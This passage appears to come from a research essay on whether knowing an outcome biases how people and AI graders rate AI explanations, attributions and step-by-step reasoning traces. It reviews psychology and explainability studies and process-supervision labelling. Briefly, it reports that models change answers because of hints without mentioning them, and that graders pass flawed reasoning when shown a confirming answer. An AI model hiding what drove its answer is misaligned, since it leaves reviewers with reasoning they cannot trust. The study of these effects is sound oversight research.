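These experiments show that outcomes can affect ratings when they should not. They do not settle whether people are also wrong to judge an event more predictable once they know it happened. Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that this judgment is often rational.

Let *H* be a claim that turns out to be true, such as "this folder holds something important", and let *S* be how strongly the agent's evidence supported it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one of Hedden's two definitions, a reviewer shows hindsight bias if E(*S* | *H*) > E(*S*), meaning that learning *H* is true raises the reviewer's best estimate of how strongly the evidence supported it. Hedden gives two independent reasons why learning that *H* is true often should raise this estimate.

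The first is that reviewers rarely have all the evidence. In one study of hindsight, mock jurors received extensive material about a railroad with a dangerous stretch of track, including expert testimony and an official warning. A long-time railroad employee would still have known things that no briefing could convey. Evidence is more often accurate than misleading, so a derailment suggests that some of what the employee knew pointed toward one. This is the same argument as the hospital calculation without the log.

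Hedden's second reason applies even to a reviewer who has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. A researcher might have raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but not remember which of two versions of a statistical formula is correct. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the researcher should conclude that the first version is almost certainly correct, although the data have not changed.

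Hedden supports this with the fact that if *A* makes *B* more likely, then *B* makes *A* more likely. Most philosophers agree that if a reliable expert told you that your evidence strongly supported *H*, you should become more confident of *H*. It follows that learning *H* should make you more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

One objection is that a perfectly rational person would already know what any evidence supports, and so would learn nothing about that from the outcome. Hedden doubts that even a perfect reasoner could be certain of what the evidence supports. But even if the objection is right, the mistake is being unsure, and revising in hindsight is still the best response to that uncertainty.

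Hedden acknowledges that the defense has limits, since people may revise too far, or revise because they want closure or to protect their self-esteem. But Hedden warns that efforts to remove hindsight bias, including keeping jurors from learning the outcome, may make judgments less accurate.

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, replies that psychologists often recognize the principles behind Hedden's argument, use them in their explanations and design their studies around them. Gerken concludes that there is ample evidence for both biases. Baron and Hershey tried to remove Actor Information decades before Hedden wrote, which supports this reply. Fischhoff also described his contribution as designing tasks that could separate hindsight bias from "the genuine learning that can come with knowing what happened".

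Gerken's reply works better against Hedden's first reason than against the second. A researcher can give participants everything the decision maker knew, but to show them how strongly that information supports a conclusion, the researcher also has to state the probability, as Baron and Hershey did.

When nobody states the probability, how far it is fair to revise an estimate after the outcome depends on how firm the estimate was. The reviewer from earlier would have put the chance of anything important in the folder at 2 percent. If that figure comes from opening thousands of similar folders, one loss should barely change it. But another reviewer might think there is a 90 percent chance that such folders never matter and a 10 percent chance that one in five does, which also averages to 2 percent. After a loss, only the second possibility is left, so this reviewer should raise the estimate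 to 20 percent, although the same revision would be an error for the first reviewer.

Even so, the agent had not learned this when it deleted the folder, so concluding that it should have estimated 20 percent would be a further mistake.

The argument can extend to people's memories of their own forecasts. The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* claims that people who trust their own judgment but are unsure exactly what they thought should take an event as a sign that they partly expected it. A reader on the LessWrong forum objected that an earlier probability doesn't change with later news. That is true, but later news can change a person's best guess about what the probability was. Reviewers who wrote down their forecasts can check them instead of guessing.

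### Bias or second thoughts?

Psychologists have offered a similar defense. In *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) asked people to judge Peter Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs and kills the man he finds in his daughter's bedroom. In one version the man is a burglar, and in the other he is the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met, collecting some of her things.

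In the first experiment, 300 participants gave Garmess two points more punishment on a scale from 0 to 10 when he killed the boyfriend. They also judged him more negligent, and in a mediation analysis this difference accounted for 1.66 of the two points.

The second experiment had 241 participants and sharpened the contrast between outcomes by having the burglar escape unharmed. It also added a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out, startling the man, who falls down the stairs. He dies if he is the boyfriend but survives if he is the burglar. When Garmess had a gun or a bat, the death made people judge Garmess more negligent, wrong, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. When he was unarmed, the outcome had no significant effect on these judgments.

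This is roughly what the Bayesian account predicts. Calling out was plainly reasonable, so the death gave readers little reason to suspect carelessness. The result also suggests that reviewers might forgive an agent that had opened the folder, checked its owner and made a backup, if the records were lost anyway. However, an earlier study by Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis, whose unarmed version Nobes and colleagues adapted, found slightly more blame when the victim was innocent, so the effect may be small rather than absent.

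Nobes and colleagues suggest that readers update their judgments sensibly. Most readers assume at first, as Garmess does, that there is a burglar upstairs. If they are right, they may never consider that the visitor could have been innocent. If the man turns out to be the boyfriend, they realize that Garmess could have called out or checked who was there. Nobes and colleagues call this "reasoned re-evaluation with the benefit of hindsight" and distinguish it from hindsight bias.

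People may well think this way, but both groups cannot be right, because Garmess knew the same things in both versions. If he should have called out before shooting the boyfriend, he should also have called out before shooting the burglar, and readers of the burglar version were too lenient. Similarly, when an agent deletes a folder that nobody needed, reviewers may never ask whether it looked inside, while reviewers who learn of a loss will ask immediately. In that case the harsher rating is the better one, and the reviewers who approved the harmless deletion made the error.

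A result from the first experiment counts against the idea that readers use the outcome to fill gaps in a doubtful account. Half the participants read the story as Garmess's testimony, and the other half read it as fact. If the outcome mainly helped people decide whether to believe him, it should have had more effect in the testimony version, but the effect was about the same in both.

Kneer and Skoczeń use the name "Rationality View" for the claim that people may properly judge an event more probable because it happened. Their main evidence against it is the side-by-side experiment, where most people gave two identical farmers the same chance of a flood although only one was flooded. This does show that people do not think a farmer's risk depends on her own luck.

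But it is weaker evidence against Hedden. A reader who sees both farmers knows about one flood and one dry year in the same circumstances. This evidence applies equally to both farmers, so even a perfect Bayesian would give them the same probability. A reader who sees only the flood has different evidence and can fairly give a higher probability. Nobes and colleagues' account also predicts the result, because seeing both endings brings both possibilities to mind.

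The expert's figure of 5 percent doesn't settle which side is right either. Once readers know the chance of a flood, learning that one happened tells them little more about that chance, so both sides would expect the gap in judged probability to shrink, as it did. The Rationality View cannot easily explain the gap in blame that remained. People may simply believe that punishment should depend partly on results.

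The clearest errors are therefore those that persist when evaluators know the odds or can observe the effort. It is much less certain how much of the ordinary hindsight shift is an error, because few studies measure how firmly people held their estimates before they learned the outcome.

Experiments on AI explanations will face a related problem. If a researcher randomly attaches harmful and harmless endings to the same trace, the ending carries no information about the reasoning. Participants who do not know this may draw an inference from the ending that would be sensible in a real review. If the researcher tells them that the endings are random and their ratings still differ between endings, the difference is harder to defend as rational.

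### Which ratings an outcome can fairly change

Reviewers have the strongest case for updating on an outcome when they are judging how careful an agent was and have only its trace. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that traces often leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers commonly test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors one of the options. Models often switch to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. A trace could similarly leave out a warning that the agent read and ignored, so a loss would be some evidence that there was such a warning.

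Baron and Hershey note that judging by outcomes is most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the evaluator, particularly if the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The same reasoning applies to a model without such a motive, because an incomplete trace gives the reviewer less information, whatever the cause. But reviewers often have better evidence than the outcome, since a log of the agent's commands may show directly whether it opened the folder.

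Rating the *soundness* of the written reasoning is a narrower task. The reviewer judges only whether a name and a date were enough to justify the deletion, so hidden checks and ignored warnings are irrelevant. The outcome can still help a reviewer who does not know how risky it is to delete such folders, as in Hedden's second argument, but it should not affect the rating of a reviewer who already knows the risk.

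The details of an outcome are better evidence of a trace's *faithfulness* than whether the outcome was harmful. Wittlin discusses *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but a search found none. The majority held that the absence of a weapon was irrelevant because the officer could not have known about it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

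The dissenters' point also applies to traces. Suppose the agent wrote that it had opened the folder and found only log files, but the folder had held only patient records. The reviewers have good reason to doubt that the agent opened it. They would have the same reason if a backup had saved every record and nobody was harmed. If the agent wrote only that the folder looked temporary, the loss doesn't contradict anything in the trace.

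Harm alone is even less informative about an *attribution*, such as a highlight on "tmp" and the date. The loss depends on what was in the folder, which the model never saw. Unless inaccurate highlights happen to be more common among harmful deletions, harm is equally likely whether or not the highlight is accurate. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who was 70 percent sure the highlight was accurate before the loss should then still be 70 percent sure afterward.

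A wrong answer can be slightly more informative than a correct one. If a highlight marks exactly the words a competent reader would use and the model still gets the answer wrong, something else may have driven the output, or the model may have used the right words badly. Removing the highlighted words and running the model again would be a much better test than looking at the outcome.

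## Ratings of attributions and written explanations

The most direct test of outcome bias would show all participants the same AI explanation, tell a random half that the output had caused harm, and compare the two groups' ratings. Eight searches of a large preprint archive found no such experiment, though they could have missed one published only in a psychology or medical journal.

The closest studies don't directly test whether knowing the outcome changes how people rate the same explanation. Some compare ratings for correct and incorrect outputs, but with a different explanation for each. Others change only the outcome of a story, but ask people about blame or pay instead of explanations. Most of the studies from before 2025 also used small models that labelled images or picked answers out of a passage. Those models are now outdated, so the results are better evidence of how people rate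 explanations than of what current systems' explanations are like.

### Correct answers get better-rated explanations

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) reports a study of 136 people, 106 of whom saw explanations. Each person read eight short passages, each with a question and an answer that supposedly came from an AI system. Four of the answers were correct and four were wrong, but nobody told the participants which or how many were correct. Participants decided whether each answer was correct, and those who saw explanations then rated the quality and helpfulness of each one on five-point scales.

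Some participants saw highlights on the passage. One set came from *integrated gradients*, a common attribution method that gradually changes a blank input into the real one and adds up how strongly each word affects the model's output along the way. The model was BERT, released in 2018. Another set came from people who had marked the words that supported their own answers, but the researchers told participants that an AI had produced everything they saw.

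Participants rated explanations of correct answers higher for both quality and helpfulness, whether the explanations were highlights or text. Correctness had a very strong effect on the quality ratings of highlights (χ² = 100.7), while the type of highlight had no significant effect overall (χ² = 5.1). Participants rated the human highlights higher in quality than integrated gradients, but only when the answer was correct. They rated the human highlights 1.2 points higher for helpfulness overall.

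Pafla and colleagues suspect that people compare the highlights with the words they would have chosen, a habit they call "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study, when they were pleased with machine highlights that fell where they expected and frustrated with the rest. This bias could explain why the human highlights lost their advantage on wrong answers, since a reader who thinks the answer is in another sentence will not be impressed by any highlight that supports the wrong answer.

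These results do not show outcome bias, because the explanations of wrong answers may have been worse. Those written by humans, for example, came from people who had misunderstood the passage. The participants also had to guess which answers were wrong, and they accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers as well as 95 percent of the correct ones. A sharper test, which the data would allow, would compare people who accepted a wrong answer with people who rejected it after seeing the same explanation.

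An earlier study, *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), found much less. It tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw the true label next to the model's prediction, then answered the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They were told to ignore whether the prediction was correct.

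For movie reviews, the students' ratings averaged 4.44 for explanations of correct predictions and 4.12 for explanations of incorrect ones. For income predictions, the averages were 5.09 and 4.64. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Hase and Bansal concluded that the students had rated the explanations on quality, as intended.

That conclusion may be too strong. Both differences favor correct predictions, by about 0.17 and 0.27 standard deviations, and a study with 32 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. But each prediction had its own explanation in this study too, so even a significant gap could have reflected a real difference in the quality of the explanations.

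### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in many ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time. The most important difference may be the question they asked raters. Pafla and colleagues asked how much an explanation helped in assessing the answer, so a highlight that supports a wrong answer may deserve a low rating. Hase and Bansal asked only whether the explanation showed the system's reasons, which it can do just as well when the system is wrong. For example, their model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An explanation that picks out "funny" and "moment" makes it easy to see why, even for a reader who disagrees with the classification.

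The wrong answers were also more blatant in the later study, because Pafla and colleagues selected machine answers that had no words in common with the right ones. A movie review, by contrast, can be mixed enough that a reader finds the wrong label somewhat reasonable.

The raters also differed in how they knew what was correct. The students were shown the true label, so their knowledge did not depend on the explanation. The other participants had to work out what was correct, partly from the explanation. If a convincing explanation persuaded someone that an answer was right, that person's high rating would look like an effect of correctness, even though the explanation had shaped their belief that the answer was correct.

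The instruction to ignore correctness probably explains less, because Fischhoff's participants could not set aside an outcome when he asked them to. But Hase and Bansal also told their raters what to look for, which may work better than only telling people what to ignore.

If the hospital asks its reviewers "Is this a good explanation?", they may think about the patient records when they answer. The question "Does this show why the agent deleted the folder?" has the same right answer whether or not the records were in the folder, although nobody has shown that reviewers who know about a loss can answer it without bias.

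### Separating belief from the quality of an explanation

González and colleagues asked participants to predict a model's answers instead of rating explanations. They tried to deal with belief bias by choosing models that people would be wrong about.

In the first experiment, 123 people predicted the answers of two versions of BERT, with or without highlights. The good version answered reading questions fairly well. The poor version, the word-matching model, picked the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Some passages also contained distractor sentences, which fool models but rarely fool people. The table shows how often participants predicted the model's answer correctly. "Plain gradients", a simpler method than integrated gradients, measures only how sensitive the output is to each word.

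| Model and passages | No explanation | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, distractors added | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Word-matching model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Word-matching model, distractors added | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Integrated gradients came out ahead with the good model, but plain gradients led by 11 points with the word-matching one on ordinary passages.

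The second experiment asked 48 people to look at highlights from two models side by side and choose the model that would perform better. They chose the good model over the word-matching one 95 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 percent with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. González and colleagues then replaced the word-matching model with a mediocre one, about 20 points less accurate than the good model. Participants still chose correctly 85 percent of the time with plain gradients, but only 52 percent with integrated gradients, about what guessing would give.

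The first choice was easy because the word-matching model's highlights looked absurd. Participants could pick the model whose highlights matched their own reading of the passage, without learning much from the explanation. With the mediocre model, both sets of highlights looked roughly sensible, so participants could no longer choose this way. In about half the comments on integrated gradients, they then complained of irrelevant words, compared with about 15 percent for plain gradients. These complaints don't show that integrated gradients is the less faithful method, since the model may have used words that people find irrelevant.

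Other researchers have used simpler controls. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with pictures of wolves and huskies in which the model was right on exactly half of the examples, so someone who relies on knowing the animals will predict the model's answers badly. Hase and Bansal balanced their examples for the same reason. Balancing stops people from scoring well by guessing the correct label, but raters may still prefer an explanation when the output is correct.

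In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict how a simulated AI sorts graphs into two invented classes, "Class A" and "Class B", using a heatmap that marks the points behind each decision. The classes have no everyday meaning, so participants have little reason to think that the AI should have chosen one or the other. The researchers also know what each decision was based on because they designed the simulation. Belief bias should therefore have little effect on ratings of such a heatmap. However, the task no longer resembles a real review, where people know what a patient record is and care about losing one.

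González and colleagues mention findings from psychology that people rely more on their beliefs when they are in a hurry, as paid online raters usually are, but think more analytically about threatening or negative material than about neutral material. When an agent causes harm, reviewers might therefore become angry and ready to blame it, or they might read its explanation more carefully than they would after a harmless deletion. These studies used neutral encyclopedia passages, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

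### Explanations that make wrong answers look right

There is better experimental evidence for the reverse effect, in which the explanation affects how correct people judge the output to be. Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020), in *Play MNIST For Me!*, ran two experiments with 349 people, using a model that reads handwritten digits from the standard MNIST image dataset. The explanation for each classification was the three most similar images from the model's training data, with their labels. When the model read a 6 as a 0, for example, participants might see three zeros that looked a lot like sixes. A comparison group saw three unrelated digits.

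Participants rated the correctness of each classification from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, wrong classifications averaged 1.82 with an explanation and 1.62 without one, a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. In the second, they averaged 1.40 and 1.24, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Explanations did not change ratings of correct classifications, perhaps because those ratings were already close to the maximum.

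The effect is modest, since nearly everyone still thought the misclassifications were wrong. Some participants may also have meant only that the error was understandable given the examples. But ratings of how *reasonable* the classifications were, which should capture that better, did not change consistently. Trust in the system as a whole depended on how many errors people had seen, and the explanations did not increase it.

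Written arguments can do the same when answers are less clear-cut. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (*Arguments that Alter Minds*, 2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to everyday questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. Ratings ran from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"). GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote short arguments for and against each answer.

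Arguments in favor of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on one set of questions and 0.45 on another, but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt an obvious answer when someone argues for it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, though, so differences between the two groups of raters may also have contributed.

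The researchers gave the same task to 17 language models. Arguments in favor of an answer raised the models' ratings whether the answer was correct or wrong. OpenAI's models raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.88 and 1.03 points, about twice as much as people did. These models are now old, but the result is a reason to check whether current AI graders are also easier to persuade than people.

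These studies strengthen the doubt about raters who must judge correctness for themselves, since a persuasive explanation can influence their judgment. If the hospital's reviewers were told what was in the folder, the explanation could no longer change their minds about it. This is one reason for an experiment that discloses the outcome at random.

Ratings may also barely depend on what an explanation contains. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) had 189 people practice choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. Everyone saw the best age after each choice. One group also got explanations with useful information, another got explanations that told them nothing new, and a third got no explanations.

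The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with them. But in a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones. If raters cannot tell a useful explanation from an empty one, their ratings must depend on something else. Shymanski and colleagues did not test whether they depend on the outcome, but even a small outcome effect could matter a lot when ratings contain so little information about content.

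### When the outcome is money or harm

In an experiment reported in *Ain't blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) had one participant, the principal, hand a risky investment decision to another, the agent, who could make it alone or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalized the agent. The researchers varied whether the principal knew how the investment had turned out before doing so.

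Principals showed a significant outcome bias, both when the agent had decided and when the agent had left the decision to the algorithm. Agents took the same level of risk and relied on the algorithm to the same extent whether principals set the rewards before or after learning the outcome.

This study comes closest to the missing experiment in how it handles outcome knowledge, but it measured rewards and penalties for the person who chose the algorithm, not ratings of explanations. In the hospital example, the equivalent would be cutting the bonus of the engineer who let the agent clean the disk. Someone could do that and still think the agent's explanation was sound, just as many of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants based punishment on the outcome but judged negligence the same either way. Some principals may also have thought it fair to share a gain or a loss, which would not mean they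 misjudged the decision.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 people one version of a story in which "Jarvis" uses a new fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot with artificial intelligence, and either knows about the side effect or does not. In one ending, a dry season leaves the pollution undiluted and many people fall seriously ill. In the other, heavy rain washes it away and nobody suffers.

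People judged the action as more wrong when it caused harm, but the effect was small, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.27. What Jarvis knew explained about ten times as much of the variation in the ratings as the outcome did. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference overall, although the effect of the outcome varied slightly among the three.

This suggests that outcomes can affect how people judge an AI agent, and that a clear statement of what the agent knew can outweigh the outcome. A good explanation might provide such a statement, but Jarvis never explains anything. The story told readers what Jarvis knew, and they had no reason to doubt it, whereas reviewers of a real agent often have reason to doubt its account.

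Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, asked 232 people to rate explanations in dangerous situations. Participants watched simulated drives in an autonomous car, with a spoken and written explanation such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Each drive appeared three times: once with an accurate explanation, once with the wrong reason, and once with both the wrong action and the wrong reason. The car drove identically and safely in all three.

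Satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.38 out of 10 when it was accurate to 3.13 when the reason was wrong and 2.20 when both parts were wrong. Confidence in the car's driving also fell, from 5.16 to 3.68 to 2.84, although participants watched the same driving. So people's opinion of an explanation can affect their opinion of the behavior it describes. After an incident, a clumsy explanation could make a reasonable action look worse, even to a reviewer who has a full record of what the agent did.

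Participants were less comfortable relying on the car, and less confident in its driving, in situations they considered riskier. But risk had no significant overall effect on their satisfaction with the explanation. This is mild evidence that people can judge the quality of an explanation separately from the danger of the situation, at least when nothing bad happens.

The other result points the opposite way. Among explanations that described the wrong action, Kaufman and colleagues found that satisfaction was 0.46 points lower when the described action would have caused a crash. However, these explanations differed in content from the others, and announcing a turn into traffic is arguably a worse mistake than announcing a harmless detour. The crash was also only hypothetical, so the result cannot show how people would rate an explanation after a real crash.

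Some outcomes change what people need from an explanation. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) looked at explanations of loan decisions. A directive explanation tells applicants what to do to get a different result, while a non-directive one might only state the threshold they failed to meet. The lender had refused the loan in all four scenarios where participants were least likely to choose the non-directive kind. That preference seems sensible, because a rejected applicant has more use for instructions than a successful one.

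People can also blame the wrong thing for a bad outcome. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defense. Each decision affected later ones, so it was hard to tell which had caused a defeat. Players often failed to identify the decisions that had hurt them and tended to blame one of the advisers. The study did not include ratings of explanations, but reviewers of a long agent session face a similar problem, because they can know that the session ended badly without knowing which of its many explained steps was at fault.

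### Are highlights especially exposed?

A highlight may be easier to reinterpret than a sentence. A reviewer can question the written claim "It looked temporary", but has to supply the argument behind a highlight on "tmp" and the date. After a loss, the reviewer may look at what wasn't highlighted, such as the folder's large size, and wonder how the model could have ignored it.

Experiments on visual hindsight bias give some support to this worry. For example, in Harley and colleagues (2004), people who already knew what a blurred picture showed overestimated how easily someone else would recognize it. By analogy, a reviewer who knows what the folder held might overestimate how clearly the listing pointed to it. But this is an inference, because recognizing a blurred picture is a different task from judging which parts of an input influenced a model. A saliency map is supposed to show what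 the model used, not what anyone should have seen.

Machine highlights are also often messy, which leaves more room for interpretation. Pafla and colleagues found that theirs were scattered across the passage and matched the human ones only about a fifth of the time, so they showed participants just the 15 highest-scoring words. Correctness strongly affected ratings of both highlights and written explanations. But the researchers asked different questions about the two formats, so the effect sizes are not comparable and do not show that highlights are more prone to outcome bias.

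Asking a narrower question leaves less room for interpretation. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) treats people's expectations of the model as a confounding factor, so it has them judge only whether a saliency map lines up with an object in the picture. People can do this without knowing the model's output or what happened next. But a map can line up with an object that the model did not use, so these judgments are weak evidence of faithfulness.

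## Labelling and grading reasoning traces with the answer in view

People who label reasoning traces often see the correct answer before they start. Developers use these labels to train other models, so they matter more than the ratings by lay users described above.

We do not know how often seeing the answer makes human labellers lenient toward a bad step. Labelling instructions show where the answer enters the process, but the experiments that measure its effect used AI graders. Those experiments also dealt with correct and incorrect answers, and none involved harm.

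### How step labels train a reward model

A *reward model* scores another model's output, so developers can pick the best of several outputs or train the other model to score higher. The simplest kind for math uses *outcome supervision*. A program checks the final answer of each solution, and the reward model learns to predict whether the answer is right. *Process supervision* trains the reward model on a label for each step of the solution instead.

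*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods at OpenAI. Its models are long out of date, but later projects have borrowed its labelling method. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to math problems with one step per line, and labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, a positive step also makes progress toward the solution, and every other step is negative. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The training set had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

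The reward model learned to predict the label at the end of each step. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct to score the whole solution. A solution with three steps, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, would score 0.85.

The reward model picked a solution with the right final answer from many candidates for 78.2 percent of the test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in math and science, the process-supervised model picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, and the outcome-supervised model did so 63.8 percent of the time.

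These tests counted a choice as right if its final answer was correct, so they cannot show whether the reward model also favored flawed solutions with correct final answers. Labelling with the answer in view might cause that mistake.

### Where the answer comes in

Lightman and colleagues did not show labellers a worked solution, to avoid biasing them toward one path. They did show the correct final answer, because it can help labellers resolve their own misunderstandings. But the answer could also reassure labellers about a step they have not understood.

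The choice of solutions gave labellers another clue. The team mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model scored highly, because it would learn the most from them. Only 14.2 percent of the labelled solutions ended correctly. For the rest, a labeller who compared the last line with the answer would know there was an error to find. This probably made labellers search harder, but it may also have led some to mark a step as wrong when it was merely odd.

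To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75 percent of the time on 30 test questions. This screens out careless labellers, but it would not reveal a bias they shared with the researchers.

Other projects have used the answer at different stages. In *MR-GSM8K* (2023), a program marked every solution with a wrong answer as incorrect, and annotators reviewed all the reasoning in the rest, so they had to look for flaws behind right answers. However, the project counted a step as negative only if it departed from the path to the correct solution, so a harmless false statement might pass. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) describes a set of 300 traces per task. The researchers included 45 traces with right answers in each set, partly because some might hide logical errors.

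The human checkers in *Beyond the First Error* (2025) decided whether an AI judge's verdict on each step, and its reasons, were sound. They also saw the true answer, so both the answer and the AI's opinion could have influenced them. In *STEPS* (2026), the annotator is an AI model that is told whether the solution was right before it looks for errors. For wrong solutions, its instructions allow it to report no error if it cannot confidently find one. Giving human labellers the same option seems sensible, since people who know that an error exists may feel they have to name something.

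Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave annotators official solutions in *Hard2Verify*. The problems came from recent math olympiads, and 78.5 percent of the responses were to open-ended questions, which often ask for a proof and have no short answer to compare. The annotators, most of whom had advanced training in mathematics, labelled 1,860 steps in 200 responses. The work included three rounds of review and took more than 500 hours.

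An official solution helps an annotator follow a difficult proof, but the model may have found a different valid route. Pandit and colleagues also counted any step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong, so an annotator who wrongly rejected an unfamiliar step would have to reject everything built on it.

### A wrong step that reaches the right answer

Suppose a backup runs for one hour at 30 gigabytes an hour and for a second hour at 60. A model has to find the average speed, and writes:

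1. The average speed is always the mean of the two speeds.
2. (30 + 60) ÷ 2 = 45.
3. The average speed is 45 gigabytes an hour.

The answer is right, because the backup copies 90 gigabytes in two hours. But step 1 is false. The mean gives the right answer here only because the two speeds lasted equally long.

A labeller who knows that the answer is 45 can see that the trace reaches it. The labeller may then skim step 1, or read it charitably as a remark about this problem, and mark it positive. The reward model then learns to score the false rule highly.

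In the next problem, the backup copies 60 gigabytes at 30 an hour and another 60 gigabytes at 60 an hour. This takes two hours and then one, so the average speed is 120 ÷ 3 = 40. A solution that uses the false rule still says 45. If the reward model gives the rule a probability of 0.95 and the other two steps 0.99 each, the solution scores 0.93. A correct solution with four steps at 0.97 each scores only 0.89, so the reward model picks the wrong one. If the labeller had rejected the rule, and the reward model had learned to give it 0.10, the wrong solution would have scored about 0.10. (All these probabilities are invented.)

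Seeing the answer can also help the labeller. Suppose the labeller believes the false rule too, and sees the second problem first. Without the answer, this labeller would approve every step. On learning that the answer is 40, the labeller rechecks the arithmetic, finds no error, and has to question the rule. The labeller would then probably reject it in the first problem too, even though the answer there is right. Believing a false rule is the kind of misunderstanding Lightman and colleagues had in mind.

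Labellers can reasonably trust a solution more when its answer is correct, since a right answer is some evidence of sound steps on the Bayesian account given earlier. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined 237 solutions to hard physics questions and found at least one false step in 107 (45 percent). Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16 percent) had a false step. A right answer should therefore make a labeller considerably less suspicious of the steps, but not certain that they are sound.

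### Graders with and without the answer

The obvious experiment is to have people label the same traces with and without seeing the answer. A single search found no such experiment, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

Judging the steps of a trace is hard enough that the answer could influence people. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93 percent of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86 percent on whether there was an error, but only 43 percent on which step contained the first error. Long traces are also tiring to read. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a trace, and many complained about its length or said that they could not connect its conclusions to its premises. Such readers may well rely on the answer, but neither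 study tested this.

Yeadon and colleagues did run the comparison on AI graders. Three models each wrote one solution to each of 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions. Physicists and AI models labelled the solutions separately, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Eight AI models, including one that had written a third of the solutions, then looked for errors, first without the correct answer and then with it. Their instructions included a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

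With the answer in view, graders' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flag and the share of sound ones they pass) rose from 0.64 to 0.80. But they flagged more of the flawed solutions only when the solution's final answer was wrong. For those, the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. For flawed solutions with a right final answer, it fell by 8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3. There were only 24 such solutions, so it isn't clear whether seeing the answer did any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

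A program that checked only the final answers would have had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on these solutions, higher than the average grader's, even though it would have missed all 24 flawed solutions with right answers.

Yeadon and colleagues then kept the solutions the same but gave seven of the graders false answers. If a solution had a wrong answer, the researchers presented that answer as correct. Graders flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a grader without the answer had correctly identified the step with the first error. After the false confirmation, the graders passed 98 of these solutions as error-free.

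The opposite change, showing graders a false answer that contradicted a sound solution, made them flag the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83 percent of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

Deferring to an answer is partly reasonable when a grader has been assured that it is correct. But reference answers can be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues found that 16 of 99 questions they checked closely had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer.

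The labels in this study have the same weakness as the human labels discussed above. Yeadon and colleagues had access to the answers when they built their standard, and they acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers.

AI judges sometimes notice bad reasoning behind a right answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models for "fallacy oversight", the tendency to overlook such reasoning. The models return a probability for each option without writing any text. Each model compared two responses with the same correct answer. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in the better response with a fallacy, the typical model's probability for that response fell by 0.83.

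These models probably had an easier task. Another AI had written the fallacies on purpose, and the models could compare each one with a sound response. The physics errors were genuine and mostly minor, and only two of the 24 undermined the argument for the right answer.

### When graders see an earlier verdict

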